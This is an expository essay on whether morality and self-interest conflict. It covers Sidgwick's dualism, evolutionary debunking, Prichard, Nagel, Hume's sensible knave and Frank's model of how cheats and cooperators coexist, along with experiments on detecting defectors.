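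Sidgwick wanted to believe in a moral order. According to *A More Reasonable Ghost*, religious anxieties influenced his whole outlook, and he resigned his college fellowship because of its religious tests. He also spent years investigating reports of psychic phenomena, and *Sidgwick, Origen, and the Reconciliation of Egoism and Morality* connects this work with the dualism. Evidence of life after death would not have been enough without evidence that the just do better there than the unjust.

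Sidgwick agreed that if a God like the one theologians describe exists, it is always in everyone's interest to promote the general happiness. But when he examined his moral convictions, he found no conviction that he would be rewarded for doing his duty, only a wish that he and everyone else would be. He refused to treat the wish as evidence, because a large proportion of human desires go unfulfilled. He also felt that virtue *ought* to bring happiness, but he thought this feeling expressed only how much practical reason needs that connection in order to be consistent.

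He left open whether such a need can ever justify a belief. But he thought that if natural science rests on assumptions that people accept only because they are strongly inclined to and cannot make sense of the world without them, it would be hard to reject a moral assumption with the same kind of support. The comparison is not very convincing. Scientists use the assumption that nature is regular to make predictions that mostly come true, whereas nobody alive can check whether the dead get what they deserve. And people who hold two conflicting beliefs can give one up instead of adding a third to reconcile them.

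Belief in divine rewards also raises a practical problem. An egoist has to know which acts God rewards, and a believer's persecutors may be just as confident as he is that God is on their side. If people know that God rewards right action, no one who does right makes a real sacrifice, because even a believer who goes to his death gains more than he loses.

### Explaining egoism away

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, reject egoism, one of Sidgwick's two principles. They are both utilitarians, and they argue that evolution explains why egoism seems self-evident. This is a debunking argument, meant to undermine a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Animals that look after themselves live longer and leave more offspring, so natural selection would have made self-concern seem reasonable even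 if it was not. Impartial concern for strangers usually makes an animal leave fewer offspring, so selection does not explain why people find benevolence reasonable. They think the best explanation is that people have grasped a truth by using reason.

The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that evolution does not favour pure egoism either, but concern for relatives. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested this when he joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Brothers share half their genes on average and first cousins an eighth, so either group carries as many copies of his genes as he does. Dying to save three brothers would spread his genes better than surviving. On Crisp's view, egoism and benevolence both depart from what evolution would produce, since an egoist who cared nothing for his brothers would not die for thirty of them, while a benevolent man would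 die for two strangers. Crisp concluded that both survive the debunking argument equally well.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the departures are not equal. Looking after oneself usually helps spread one's genes, and when it harms relatives, the gains and losses are hard to calculate. Helping strangers at one's own expense seldom helps spread one's genes at all. This seems right as a claim about evolution, but the difference is one of degree, and they call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

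Crisp also pointed out that nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 just because evolution explains why people can do arithmetic. They answer that our ancestors needed correct arithmetic to survive, whereas true moral beliefs would have given them no advantage. A defender of egoism can reply that if reason can discover moral truths that were useless to our ancestors, it can also discover ones that happened to be useful.

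Andes (2019) makes a similar point in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, arguing that benevolence is open to debunking too. More importantly, he thinks debunking arguments are irrelevant to the dualism if, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer hold, people can grasp self-evident truths directly through reason. So debunking defeats either both principles or neither.

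Kahane (2014) raises a different problem. If evolution undermines the belief that one's own interests matter specially, it should also undermine the belief that suffering is bad, since animals that hate pain survive better. Utilitarians can hardly give up that belief, but if they find a way to defend it, egoists may be able to defend theirs the same way.

If the debunking argument did succeed, it would undermine more than egoism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that all reasons for action are impartial. A mother who can save either her own child or two strangers would then have most reason to save the strangers, unless saving her child would do more good in the long run. Most people would doubt the argument rather than accept this conclusion.

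### Are people really separate?

Sidgwick supported egoism by saying that the distinction between persons is fundamental. Parfit questioned this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Most people think that a man of 70 is the same person as he was at 20 because of some deep further fact, such as having the same soul. Parfit thought there is only a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. The direct links between the two ends can be weak, so a young smoker may have little in common with the old man who will live with his ruined lungs. Parfit wrote that when he accepted this view, the difference between his life and other people's seemed smaller.

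The argument challenges egoists because they demand impartiality within a single life. They say it makes no difference *when* a pain occurs, so it is irrational to care less about next year's toothache than about today's. As Singer and de Lazari-Radek recount, Parfit replied that one can just as well say it makes no difference *who* has the toothache. He came to think this argument has some force but is not decisive. An egoist can answer that he will feel his own toothache next year but will never feel his neighbour's.

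The egoist can give this answer even if he has no soul. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from an article by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, points out that a chain of connected experiences is still distinct from other chains, so an egoist can say that it is rational for him to make his own chain as good as possible. Crisp is more impressed by a Buddhist view on which nothing that could count as a self lasts from one moment to the next. If only moments of consciousness exist, it is hard to say whose long-term interest the egoist is serving, but it still makes sense to say that the world is better with less pain in it.

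Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in 2006 and now doubts it. He asks readers to imagine two planets. Rational beings on one throw away happiness for no reason. The beings on the other sacrifice their own good for others and attach no importance to whose good it is. He finds the rationality of the first group more doubtful. The comparison suggests that egoism is easier to doubt than the claim that happiness is worth having, though an egoist might say that both groups are making a mistake.

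A person who accepts this solution and stops believing in lasting selves gives up the egoist's reason for stealing, but also the ordinary reason for saving for retirement. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons when it lets large gains to some people make up for the ruin of others. If people are not really separate, that objection loses much of its force. The Buddhist view requires giving up even more. Crisp acknowledges that in a world of mere moments, talk of actions and reasons tends to give way to talk of events and how good they are. In such a world, things might go better if the soldier stayed at his post, but he would have no reason to stay.

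### Weighing the two kinds of reason

Parfit and Crisp have also proposed a less drastic solution. Sidgwick assumed that each principle is meant to settle what a person should do. If each instead provides reasons that can be stronger or weaker, a person's own good may outweigh other people's in some cases and not in others. Parfit (2016), in *Conflicting reasons*, thinks there are truths about when one outweighs the other, but that they are imprecise.

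Suppose, for illustration, that a person's own good counts somewhere between 2 and 20 times as much as a stranger's, and that no more exact figure is correct. A soldier can save some strangers by giving up his life, and each of them would live as long as he would. If he can save 50, he has most reason to do it. If he can save five, he has sufficient reason either to do it or to save himself. If he can save only one, he has most reason to save himself. Sidgwick's dualism gives no answer in any of these cases, so weighing is a big improvement if the weights exist.

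A drawback of this view is that reason does not always support morality. Parfit imagines a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live slightly longer. Suppose you would live another 30 years and she would live another 31. A utilitarian would say that it is wrong to save yourself. But Parfit says the moral reason against it is weak, because the outcome would be only slightly worse, while your reason to go on living is strong. You would therefore have sufficient reason to act wrongly.

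Singer and de Lazari-Radek reject this description. They say that, considered impartially, the stranger's 31 years give you a slightly stronger reason to save her than your 30 years give you to save yourself. Calling one reason weak and the other strong already assumes that your own life has special importance for you. They are right, but most people do assume this, and your own years need to count only about 4 per cent more than hers for you to have more reason to save yourself. Because such a small difference is enough, we can learn almost nothing from the case about how much weight self-interest has when the stakes for others are much higher.

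Crisp suggested a version on which the general good nearly always wins. A person could refuse to promote it only when doing so would require a huge sacrifice to give trivial benefits to a great many people who were already better off. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that this would do little damage to morality, but they ask why benevolence should get so much more weight than self-interest. Without an answer, someone who gives more weight to his own interests can claim that his intuitions are as good as anyone else's.

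Skorupski uses another case to compare the views. Fred and his comrades are defending a position against an evil enemy when a grenade lands among them. Fred is most likely to survive if he runs away, and next most likely if he throws himself to the ground. But he will save the most people if he throws himself on the grenade.

| View | What Fred has most reason to do |
|---|---|
| Rational egoism | Run away |
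| Impartial benevolence | Throw himself on the grenade |
| Weighing, with enough extra weight on his own good | Throw himself to the ground |
| The dualism of practical reason | No answer |

Ordinary morality forbids Fred to run away but allows either of the other choices. He throws himself on the grenade because he thinks that is what he has most reason to do. Anyone who gives his own life enough extra weight must say that Fred was brave but mistaken. Skorupski thinks Fred was right. He argues that a person's reasons to pursue his own good come from what it is reasonable for him to desire, much as reasons to thank someone come from gratitude. He also argues that the general good overrides both kinds of reason when it is clear what would promote it. Sidgwick's egoist would deny that it overrides his own good.

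Hills (2003) argues in *The Significance of the Dualism of Practical Reason* that this kind of disagreement also defeats the weighing view. Utilitarianism with a bias towards oneself still requires an egoist to give some weight to everyone's good, but it gives her no reason to accept that requirement. Replacing utilitarianism with a morality of rights and promises would not help, because she can ask why she should care about those. She does not contradict herself by refusing, and anyone who calls her unreasonable for ignoring other people is assuming what she denies.

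## The view that virtue needs no support from self-interest

An egoist who asks why she should care about other people's good usually wants an answer that appeals to her own good. Prichard thought that no such answer could show she had a duty, and that moral philosophers since Plato had been mistaken to look for one. On his view, people who owe a debt ought to pay it because they owe it, whether or not paying makes them happier.

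### Wanting another person's good

In his 1726 sermon *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour*, Butler attacks the common assumption that concern for oneself is natural while concern for others needs a special explanation. He distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from desires for particular things, such as food, revenge or a friend's recovery. People enjoy eating because they have an appetite for food, and would get no such pleasure from swallowing a stone. Since happiness consists in getting things one wants, a person who had only self-love, and no desire for anything else, could not become happy.

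Wanting another person's good is one of these particular desires. It is different from self-love, but so is ambition. A man who ruins himself to destroy an enemy is no more acting from self-love than one who ruins himself to save a friend. Butler thought that pride, revenge and sensual pleasure damage people's interests much more often than benevolence does. He added that a benevolent man who fails still has the satisfaction of having tried to do good, whereas an ambitious man who fails has no such consolation.

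Butler thought people miss this because they confuse happiness with property. Someone who gives away $100 has $100 less, but she may be just as happy if she had no use for the money. A man benefits just as much from sunlight when his neighbours enjoy it too.

An egoist may say that a man who helps a stranger across the street, like the soldier on the grenade, did what he wanted and so was serving himself. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, answers that this confuses the subject of a desire (the person who has it) with its object (what that person wants). The desire is the helper's, but its object is the stranger's safe crossing. The word "satisfaction" makes the confusion easier. A desire is satisfied when its object comes about, but a person is satisfied when he feels pleased, and either can happen without the other. People who achieve fame are sometimes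 disappointed, and people also work for things they do not expect to live to see. Moran points out that Butler himself wrote too loosely here, as if pleasure always followed when a desire was satisfied.

These arguments count against psychological egoism, but a rational egoist can accept them and still say that people should pursue only what makes their own lives go better. Butler came close to agreeing. He allowed that "when we sit down in a cool hour", we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not make us less happy. This did not threaten his defense of virtue, because he believed that God would reconcile duty and interest. An egoist who does not share that belief can use Butler's concession to reject every real sacrifice.

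### Why a benefit cannot prove a duty

Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, makes no such concession. He describes someone who has always accepted that he should keep his promises, but begins to find this irksome and asks for proof that he should. Suppose a plumber has promised to mend a neighbour's boiler on Saturday for $50, then gets an offer of $300 for another job that day and asks whether he is really bound to keep his promise. A friend persuades him that the neighbour will recommend him to customers worth $1,000. Prichard would say that the friend has only made the plumber want to keep his promise, much as a doctor makes a patient want to take a medicine by explaining that it will cure him. The friend has not shown that he is bound to keep it, because the prospect of $1,000 would have been just as good a reason to mend the boiler if he had never promised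 anything.

Prichard returned to the subject in his 1928 lecture "Duty and Interest" (in Prichard 2002), arguing that anyone who tries to establish a necessary connection between duty and interest is committed to saying that our only duty is to do what is to our advantage. That follows if the advantage is what makes an act a duty, but not from the coincidence thesis alone, because two things can always go together without one explaining the other. Butler could consistently say that honesty always benefits honest people and that they ought to be honest for some other reason. So Prichard's objection does not refute the coincidence thesis, but it means the thesis cannot explain why anyone has a duty.

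Prichard also rejected the idea that duties depend on good results. When people ask why they should pay a debt, he says, they do not answer that the creditor's comfort is good. He adds that if pain's badness were the reason not to hurt others, it would equally be a reason not to hurt oneself. Yet people call hurting oneself for no reason foolish rather than wrong, he notes.

Prichard concluded that people recognise their duties directly, as they recognise that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Argument can help by supplying missing facts. For example, a man may see nothing wrong with a funny story until he realises that it will hurt a listener. Once he knows all the relevant facts, Prichard thinks, there is nothing left to prove. Someone who doubts that he should pay his debts should put himself, at least in imagination, in the position of owing one, just as someone who doubts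 that 7 × 4 = 28 should do the sum again.

The comparison with arithmetic is less reassuring than Prichard suggests, because people who redo a sum nearly always agree. He explained moral disagreement by saying that some people are less morally developed, or have not thought carefully enough about the facts. Neither explanation easily fits Sidgwick, who thought about duty for decades and found the egoist's principle self-evident too.

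### Another person's pain

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to give an argument where Prichard thought none was possible. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he compared concern for others with concern for one's own future. A woman who knows she will have a toothache next month has a reason to see a dentist now, even if she now feels no pain and has no desire to go. If she ignores that reason, she treats next month as less real than today. Nagel thought that if she ignores other people's pain, she treats them as less real than herself. Piper explains in *Nagel's Internalism* that Nagel used "pure altruism" to mean that one person's interest directly influences what another does, simply because that interest is itself a reason to act.

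According to Thomas, in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, Nagel meant to show that anyone who refuses to be moved by moral considerations is implicitly a solipsist, a person who believes that only his own mind exists. The woman with the toothache can think of the pain as hers, or impersonally, as the pain of one person among many who are equally real. Nagel held that she must be able to make the same judgement about what there is reason to do from both points of view. Suppose each person has a reason to relieve only her own pain. Thinking impersonally, the woman would then see that a certain person has a reason to call the dentist, but this would not move her to want the call made, even though she is that person. Nagel concluded that the pain must give everyone a reason to want it to stop.

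Korsgaard notes that Nagel thought this was especially clear when other people fail to respond to one's reasons. A train passenger might put a heavy trunk down on a woman's foot and, when she tells him it hurts, reply that her pain is no concern of his. Most people in her place would think he was ignoring a reason to move the trunk, not merely wish that he would move it.

An egoist can resist this argument much as she can Sidgwick's, by saying that other people's pain is just as real as hers but gives reasons only to them. She can push the trunk off her foot without thinking that its owner had a reason to move it. She can add, as in reply to Parfit, that she will feel next month's toothache herself. Nagel eventually abandoned the argument, though Thomas wants to revive it.

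Nagel, in *The limits of objectivity*, relies instead on an example. A man in hospital with severe burns from a fire understands why his pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel replies, "This question is crazy." A determined egoist can go on asking, so the example is not a proof. But it makes it very hard to believe that other people's pain gives us no reasons at all, since the man would lose nothing if a nurse helped his neighbour. It does not settle how much he should give up for his neighbour if there is only one dose left.

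### The wrong reason

Suppose an egoist who cares nothing for other people finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. Suppose also that this is wrong according to Gauthier's theory, although that is doubtful when the victim has so little to offer. On this theory, the egoist's mistake was that he failed to act as he would have if he had the disposition that served him best. That is a mistake of prudence, like failing to save for retirement. The homeless man comes into the explanation only because he would have insisted on a rule against beatings as a condition of cooperating, and the egoist would have gained from an agreement that included it.

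Hurka (2014), in *Underivative Duty*, finds this kind of objection in Prichard, who complained that a theory can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. One way to test the objection is to change the facts. If the homeless man suffers just as much, but the egoist would gain nothing from any agreement that protected him, the egoist no longer has a reason to leave him alone. If the victim is instead a company that feels nothing but has just as much to offer, the egoist has as strong a reason to respect its interests as if it could suffer. In both cases, suffering matters only through its effect on the bargain. Hassan, in *Virtue & The Problem of Egoism in Schopenhauer's Moral Philosophy*, quotes Nagel's contrary view that moral requirements "have their source in the claims of other persons".

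Guilt and blame fit Nagel's view better. If the egoist later felt guilty, he would think about the man's injuries, not about the benefits he himself had missed. A cancer patient who chooses homeopathy over chemotherapy may make a much worse mistake about his own interests than the egoist did, but nobody blames him in the same way.

The objection is not decisive, though. It is strongest if people have reasons that do not depend on what they care about, as Prichard and Nagel believed, but many philosophers doubt that such reasons exist. These philosophers may say that morality consists in caring about people like the homeless man, but then they have no argument for an egoist who does not care. Gauthier can at least tell the egoist that he has made a mistake. Any argument addressed to someone who cares only about himself has to mention his interests at some point, so it is a little unfair to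 criticize Gauthier's for doing so. Gauthier can also accept that people who do care about the homeless man treat him well for his own sake.

Gauthier's account also describes part of ordinary moral life accurately. People often experience duty as a burden, which they accept reluctantly because they want to live among others who accept it too. Much everyday decency depends on reputation and returned favours. This is a good reason to accept his theory as an account of cooperation, but the theory does not explain why the beating was wrong, which was mainly because of what it did to the homeless man.

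### Someone who does not care

An egoist can reply that Prichard and Nagel have described how decent people think without giving him any reason to think that way. He is right if a reason has to appeal to something he already wants. But a justification may not have to persuade everyone, just as a mathematical proof can be correct even if someone refuses to follow it.

Advice about one's own interests can fail to persuade too. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a man with gout who decides to enjoy the food he likes now and put up with the pain later. If he does not care about next year, telling him how much he will suffer will not change his mind. Most people would still say he has a reason to look after himself. Anyone who thinks a justification must motivate the person who hears it therefore has to give up rational egoism along with morality. Defenders of the instrumental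 theory of rationality would accept this, but then they cannot say it is always rational to put one's own good first.

Moran's lecture gives another reason not to treat self-interest as the natural starting point. A squirrel that jumps to another branch to get some nuts does not first think that its own hunger matters more than other squirrels' hunger, and people act like this much of the time. Moran borrows an example from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, in which someone can want to learn the clarinet without attaching any importance to the fact that he will be the one who plays it. The thought that one's own life deserves special concern comes later, when a person looks at his life from the outside. Selfish people need not be fond of themselves. In the film *Groundhog Day*, a woman tells the selfish Phil that he will never love anyone but himself, and he replies that he doesn't even like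 himself.

If Moran is right, an egoist who says that everything he does must benefit him relies on a principle, and we can ask him to defend it. He might answer, as Sidgwick did, that it is self-evident. Prichard said the same about duties, so neither the egoist nor Prichard can object that the other has no proof.

Prichard still leaves one of Sidgwick's questions unanswered. The soldier at his post may be sure that he has a duty to stay, and still ask whether he has more reason to do his duty than to save his life. Prichard would tell him to consider the duty again, but the soldier never doubted it. Prichard also says that when two duties conflict, people should act on the greater one, but this does not help the soldier, because he is comparing a duty with an interest.

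### Help that benefits the helper

If duties do not depend on self-interest, it may seem that anyone who benefits from helping others is not really virtuous. Kant discusses a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even children, because it is good for business. Kant says that the merchant does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it. Prichard similarly says that a man who pays his bills because he is afraid of being taken to court has done what he ought to do, though not in the way he ought to do it.

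Whether these men are virtuous depends on what they would do if their incentives changed. Fehige (2009) argues in *The Weight of Self-Love in Benevolence and Virtue* that a person's virtue depends on her preferences about every possible situation, including those she will never face. Suppose that Mary always prefers whatever produces the most happiness, but has never had to give anything up for it. We cannot tell from her record whether she would be willing to make a sacrifice. Nor can we tell from the merchant's record whether he would overcharge the child if he could profit from it, and if he would, he is not virtuous.

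Kant was also reluctant to give full credit to people who help out of sympathy. He describes a man who delights in making others happy, with no thought of profit or vanity, and says the man deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem. If grief then destroyed the man's sympathy, and he went on helping only because he ought to, Kant thinks his conduct would have moral worth for the first time, because sympathy, like the love of honour, only happens to lead people to do the right thing. Butler had also put benevolence on the same level as ambition, though he did so to defend benevolence. Kant is right that sympathy can run out, but a sense of duty can fail too, especially in people who are mistaken about their duties. And the sympathetic man is not selfish just because he enjoys helping. As Butler would say, he enjoys it because he already cares about the people he helps.

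Arthur Schopenhauer, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, thought that only compassion gives an action moral worth. According to Hassan, he considered self-interested actions morally indifferent and condemned only malicious ones. He explained compassion by claiming that the separation between people is an illusion. One objection is that, on this view, a compassionate person is only trying to relieve his own suffering. Moran's account of love avoids this problem. A mother's happiness may depend partly on her son's, but she knows that he has his own life to lead and that she cannot live it for him.

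Most people who help others have more than one motive. Prichard thought that the best actions combine a good desire with a sense of duty, as when a doctor treats patients both because she is interested in them and because she ought to. One motive may also be a personal reward. Suppose a woman gives $1,000 to a hospital, which puts her name on a wall. If she would have given $1,000 anyway, the reward does not make her any less generous. If she would have given only $600, she was generous, but she was also buying some recognition. If she would have given nothing without the reward, her concern for the patients may still be real, but it was too weak to make her give by itself. She may not know which is true. Moran quotes Kant's remark that no one can prove from experience that a hidden motive was absent.

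Fehige shows that it is hard to believe a virtuous person must give her own good no weight. If virtue were concern only for other people, Mary would be less than fully virtuous for refusing to suffer 10,000 units of pain to give Rose one unit of pleasure. But if virtue includes concern for her own happiness, she can become more virtuous by booking a massage, which also sounds wrong.

In *Self-Interest, Altruism, and Virtue*, Hurka (1997) suggests that it is good to care about one's own good, and that selfish people go wrong by caring about it out of proportion to the good of others. He also thinks that common-sense morality can consistently permit an act even when its motive is not the best one. For example, a woman who spends $1,000 on a holiday may do nothing wrong, even if it would have been better of her to want to give the money to a poor family.

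## Does virtue that costs its possessor invite cheating?

If honesty sometimes costs honest people money, it may not last. They have a reason to make an exception whenever one looks safe, and they could talk themselves into it. Even if they never do, cheats have a reason to learn to pass for honest people, because the more readily people trust those who seem honest, the more a cheat can gain by seeming honest.

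### Hume's knave

Hume argues in the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that almost every virtue serves the interest of the person who has it. He allows one possible exception, justice, by which he mainly means respecting property and keeping promises. A "sensible knave" may think that a single dishonest act would add a lot to his fortune without noticeably harming society. The knave accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but he thinks the wisest man follows the rule and "takes advantage of all the exceptions".

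Ordinary life gives the knave occasional chances to cheat safely, so he does not need a magic ring. He also agrees with honest people nearly all the time, which makes his reasoning more tempting to them than a career thief's. A bookkeeper who has been honest for twenty years could become a knave by cheating once.

One of Hume's replies is that knaves get caught. Each crime is risky, and the knave also takes bigger risks than he planned. He intends to cheat "with moderation and secrecy", but then gives in to an unusually tempting opportunity. Suppose he resolves to cheat only when the chance of discovery is one in 100. If he does this ten times, his chance of being caught is just under 10 per cent. But if success makes him careless and he starts accepting chances of one in ten, his chance of being caught over the next ten frauds is 65 per cent. This is a good argument for people who doubt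 their own self-control, as most people should. It is much weaker against a cool-headed knave, or someone who will only get one good opportunity.

Hume's other reply is that peace of mind is worth more than anything the knave can steal. Honest people can look back on their conduct with satisfaction, and the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost almost nothing. Even a knave whom nobody suspects has given these up, or at least the enjoyment of his own character, for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Hume admits, though, that it will be hard to find an answer that satisfies a man who feels no revulsion at the knave's reasoning.

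### Why critics find Hume's replies incomplete

*Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) treats the reply about peace of mind as a claim about pleasure and argues that it fails. Guilt gives a person with a conscience a reason to avoid cheating, but the knave is asking whether to have a conscience at all. Hume also thought that what makes people happy depends on their temperament, so quiet study may not please a man who loves racehorses. And some people steal for things more important than trinkets, as a father might if he embezzled to pay for his daughter's operation.

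According to the article, Hume knew that his argument failed, and offered it because it is generally true and good for society. This reading has some support in a passage a few pages before the knave appears, where Hume says that truths harmful to society will give way to "errors, which are salutary and advantageous". The passage is not conclusive, since Hume was introducing a theory that he thought was both true and useful.

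The philosopher Annette Baier defended Hume by denying that there is any neutral point of view from which to compare the knave's idea of his interest with an honest person's. If she is right, Hume could only describe what honest people value. His description explains why they are seldom tempted, but it gives the knave no reason to change.

Allan, in *Answering the Free-Rider*, finds another gap. Hume sometimes writes as if people had to choose between keeping the rules of justice and having no such rules, but the knave does not face that choice. Society survives a good deal of cheating, and he wants it to survive because he profits from other people's honesty.

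The philosopher J. L. Mackie tried to repair Hume's case by comparing dispositions instead of acts, as Gauthier did. In his example, the best result for a candidate's supporters would be to win an election by one vote, with the surplus voters free to do something more useful that day. But nobody can arrange this, so they all have to vote. Mackie thought that people similarly cannot arrange to cheat only when cheating is best for them, so they have to choose a general disposition, and an honest one is worth having.

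Allan replies that people's minds are more compartmentalised than this. A devout Catholic may use contraception, an environmentalist may drop litter, and a convicted thief may be a loving father. If people can keep such exceptions separate from the rest of their lives, some can also be honest with a few exceptions. He concludes that no appeal to self-interest will convince every knave, though the rest of us can still condemn knaves and pass laws against what they do. Browne (2005), in *Morality and rationality*, similarly concludes that neither prudence nor guilt supports keeping strictly to the rules of justice.

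Baldwin (2004), in *Hume's knave and the interests of justice*, defends Hume by arguing that the knave does not undermine his explanation of how the rules of justice arise and why people come to approve of them. This is compatible with Allan's conclusion, because everyone can benefit from a practice, and approve of it, even if somebody could occasionally gain by breaking its rules.

People who are honest because they believe honesty always benefits them are therefore the most likely to start cheating. The first time they clearly see that it doesn't, they have no reason left to be honest. People who find cheating repugnant already know that honesty can leave them worse off, so they still have their reason to refuse when they discover a safe opportunity to cheat.

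### Frank's model

Even if honest people never waver, cheats can imitate them. The economist Robert Frank thought this imitation limits how common honesty can become but does not eliminate it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he argues that a blush may embarrass a liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage when people need to trust you.

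In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every cheat has a letter D on his forehead. Cheats could then deal only with each other and would die out. In reality, they survive because investigating everybody's character takes a lot of effort.

Suppose that two cooperators who deal with each other earn 4 each, and two cheats earn 2 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator who trusts him, he earns 6 and she earns nothing. Suppose also that people meet at random, that a share *h* of them are cooperators, and that whichever type earns more becomes more common.

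If nobody can tell cooperators from cheats, a cooperator averages 4*h* and a cheat averages 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 2 + 4*h*. The cheat always earns 2 more, so cooperators gradually disappear. If everyone can tell them apart at no cost, cooperators deal only with each other and earn 4, while cheats earn 2, so the cheats disappear.

Now suppose that a cooperator can check people, which lowers her payoff by 1 but lets her turn away cheats until she finds another cooperator. She then gets 4 − 1 = 3, however many cheats there are. If she trusts the first person she meets, she averages 4*h*. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when 4*h* is less than 3, that is, when *h* is below three-quarters.

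- Below three-quarters, cooperators check and earn 3. Cheats have to deal with each other and earn 2, so the share of cooperators rises.
- Above three-quarters, cooperators stop checking and earn between 3 and 4. Cheats now earn more than 5, so the share of cooperators falls.

The population moves towards three-quarters cooperators from both sides. At that point, cooperators do equally well whether they check or not, so some may check while others do not. Cheats also do as well as cooperators if half the population are cooperators who check, a quarter are cooperators who trust everyone, and a quarter are cheats. A trusting cooperator meets another cooperator three times in four and averages 3. A cheat meets a trusting cooperator one time in four and earns 6. Otherwise he ends up dealing with another cheat and earns 2, so he also averages 3.

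So honesty invites cheating, but only up to a point, much as Friedman expected among bookkeepers. Because some cheating remains, everyone earns 3 instead of the 4 they would earn if all were cooperators and had no need to check.

In the model, once the proportions of honest people and cheats stop changing, both groups earn the same, so an egoist who could choose his own character would have no financial reason to prefer either.

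The result also depends on how much checking lowers the checker's payoff. If the reduction is *k*, checking stops being worthwhile when 4 − *k* = 4*h*, so the population settles at *h* = 1 − *k*/4.

| Cost of checking (*k*) | Share of cooperators | What everyone earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 3 |
| 1.5 | 62.5% | 2.5 |
| More than 2 | 0% | 2 |

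A population can sustain more honest people when checking is easy, as with a phone call to a former employer. As *k* rises, the honest share falls to about half just below 2, then drops to zero above 2, because a cooperator who checks then earns less than cheats earn from each other.

Cooperators must also be able to walk away. Suppose that a cooperator who discovers a cheat has to deal with him anyway, and can protect herself only by defecting too. If checking reduces her payoff by 1, it earns her 4*h* + 2(1 − *h*) − 1, or 2*h* + 1. This is better than blind trust only if fewer than half the population are honest, but then it is less than the 2 a cheat is sure of, so honesty would die out. Beraldo and Sugden, in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, use a different model and reach a similar conclusion about the value of walking away. Their traders are anonymous, and working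 together is occasionally more profitable than cheating. Cooperation survives because people can decline to take part, which keeps cheating from becoming too common.

### How well people spot cheats

In these calculations, a cooperator who checks a partner always learns the truth. Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published an experiment in 1993 that tested how much people can actually learn about each other. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports that 99 people talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other for a few dollars. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem trustworthy. Each person predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

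Sparks and colleagues ran three similar studies and combined them with the original and two earlier replications, for a total of about 1,370 predictions. They found no ability to predict defection in one of their own studies. Across all six studies, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected. For example, players who predicted cooperation from 60 per cent of defectors would have predicted it from about 77 per cent of cooperators.

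That is only slightly better than guessing. Suppose that a cooperator in Frank's model lives in a population that is three-quarters honest and has a conversation this informative with each possible partner. If she deals only with people she trusts afterwards, the chance that her partner is honest rises from 75 to about 79 per cent. This adds about 0.17 to her average earnings, so the information would not be worth paying 1 for.

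Gauthier's condition is not met either. Even if nine people in ten are honest, his example requires honest people to succeed in cooperating with each other more than 2.1 times as often as cheats succeed in exploiting them. Here, honest people would trust each other only about 1.3 times as often as they trust cheats.

In Friedman's example of the bookkeeper, honesty pays if honest applicants are more than about 1.7 times as likely as thieves to get the job. A choosier employer with the same skill at telling them apart could exceed that ratio by rejecting more than three-quarters of the thieves, but he would also reject about 60 per cent of the honest applicants.

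Real employers can learn more than a stranger learns in half an hour, because they can talk to people who have known an applicant for years. The little evidence in the studies on whether knowing someone helps is mixed. The few acquaintances in a study by the economist Jeannette Brosig predicted each other's choices perfectly, but those in one of the studies by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance.

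People may also need to know what they are looking for to spot a cheater. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then chose whether to keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive double, and guessed what the others had done. Of their 206 guesses about how their partners had treated them, 109 were correct, and chance alone would have produced about 108.

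Most of the students seem to have assumed that others would behave as they did. In 87 per cent of cases, their guess about a partner matched their own choice towards that partner. An earlier experiment had linked folded arms, leaning back and touching the face or hands to selfish choices, but here these cues predicted nothing. Once their own choices were accounted for, students were somewhat more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a test of callousness and manipulation. Such people may succeed partly through charm.

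Manson and colleagues point out that players who know about the game can discuss it and make promises, so part of their task is to detect lies. That may explain why the earlier players did better. The earlier experiments are therefore a better guide to job interviews and business deals, where both sides know what is at stake, while the small-talk experiment is more like meeting someone at a party.

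A deeper problem for Frank's theory is that a blush is good evidence of a conscience only while people without one cannot blush, or keep from blushing, at will. Manson and colleagues note that any mutation that let cheats signal honesty as easily as honest people do would spread. Binmore (2006), a game theorist who calls himself an old Hobbist, complains that people keep reviving an idea he had thought was dead, that we can reliably read each other's dispositions.

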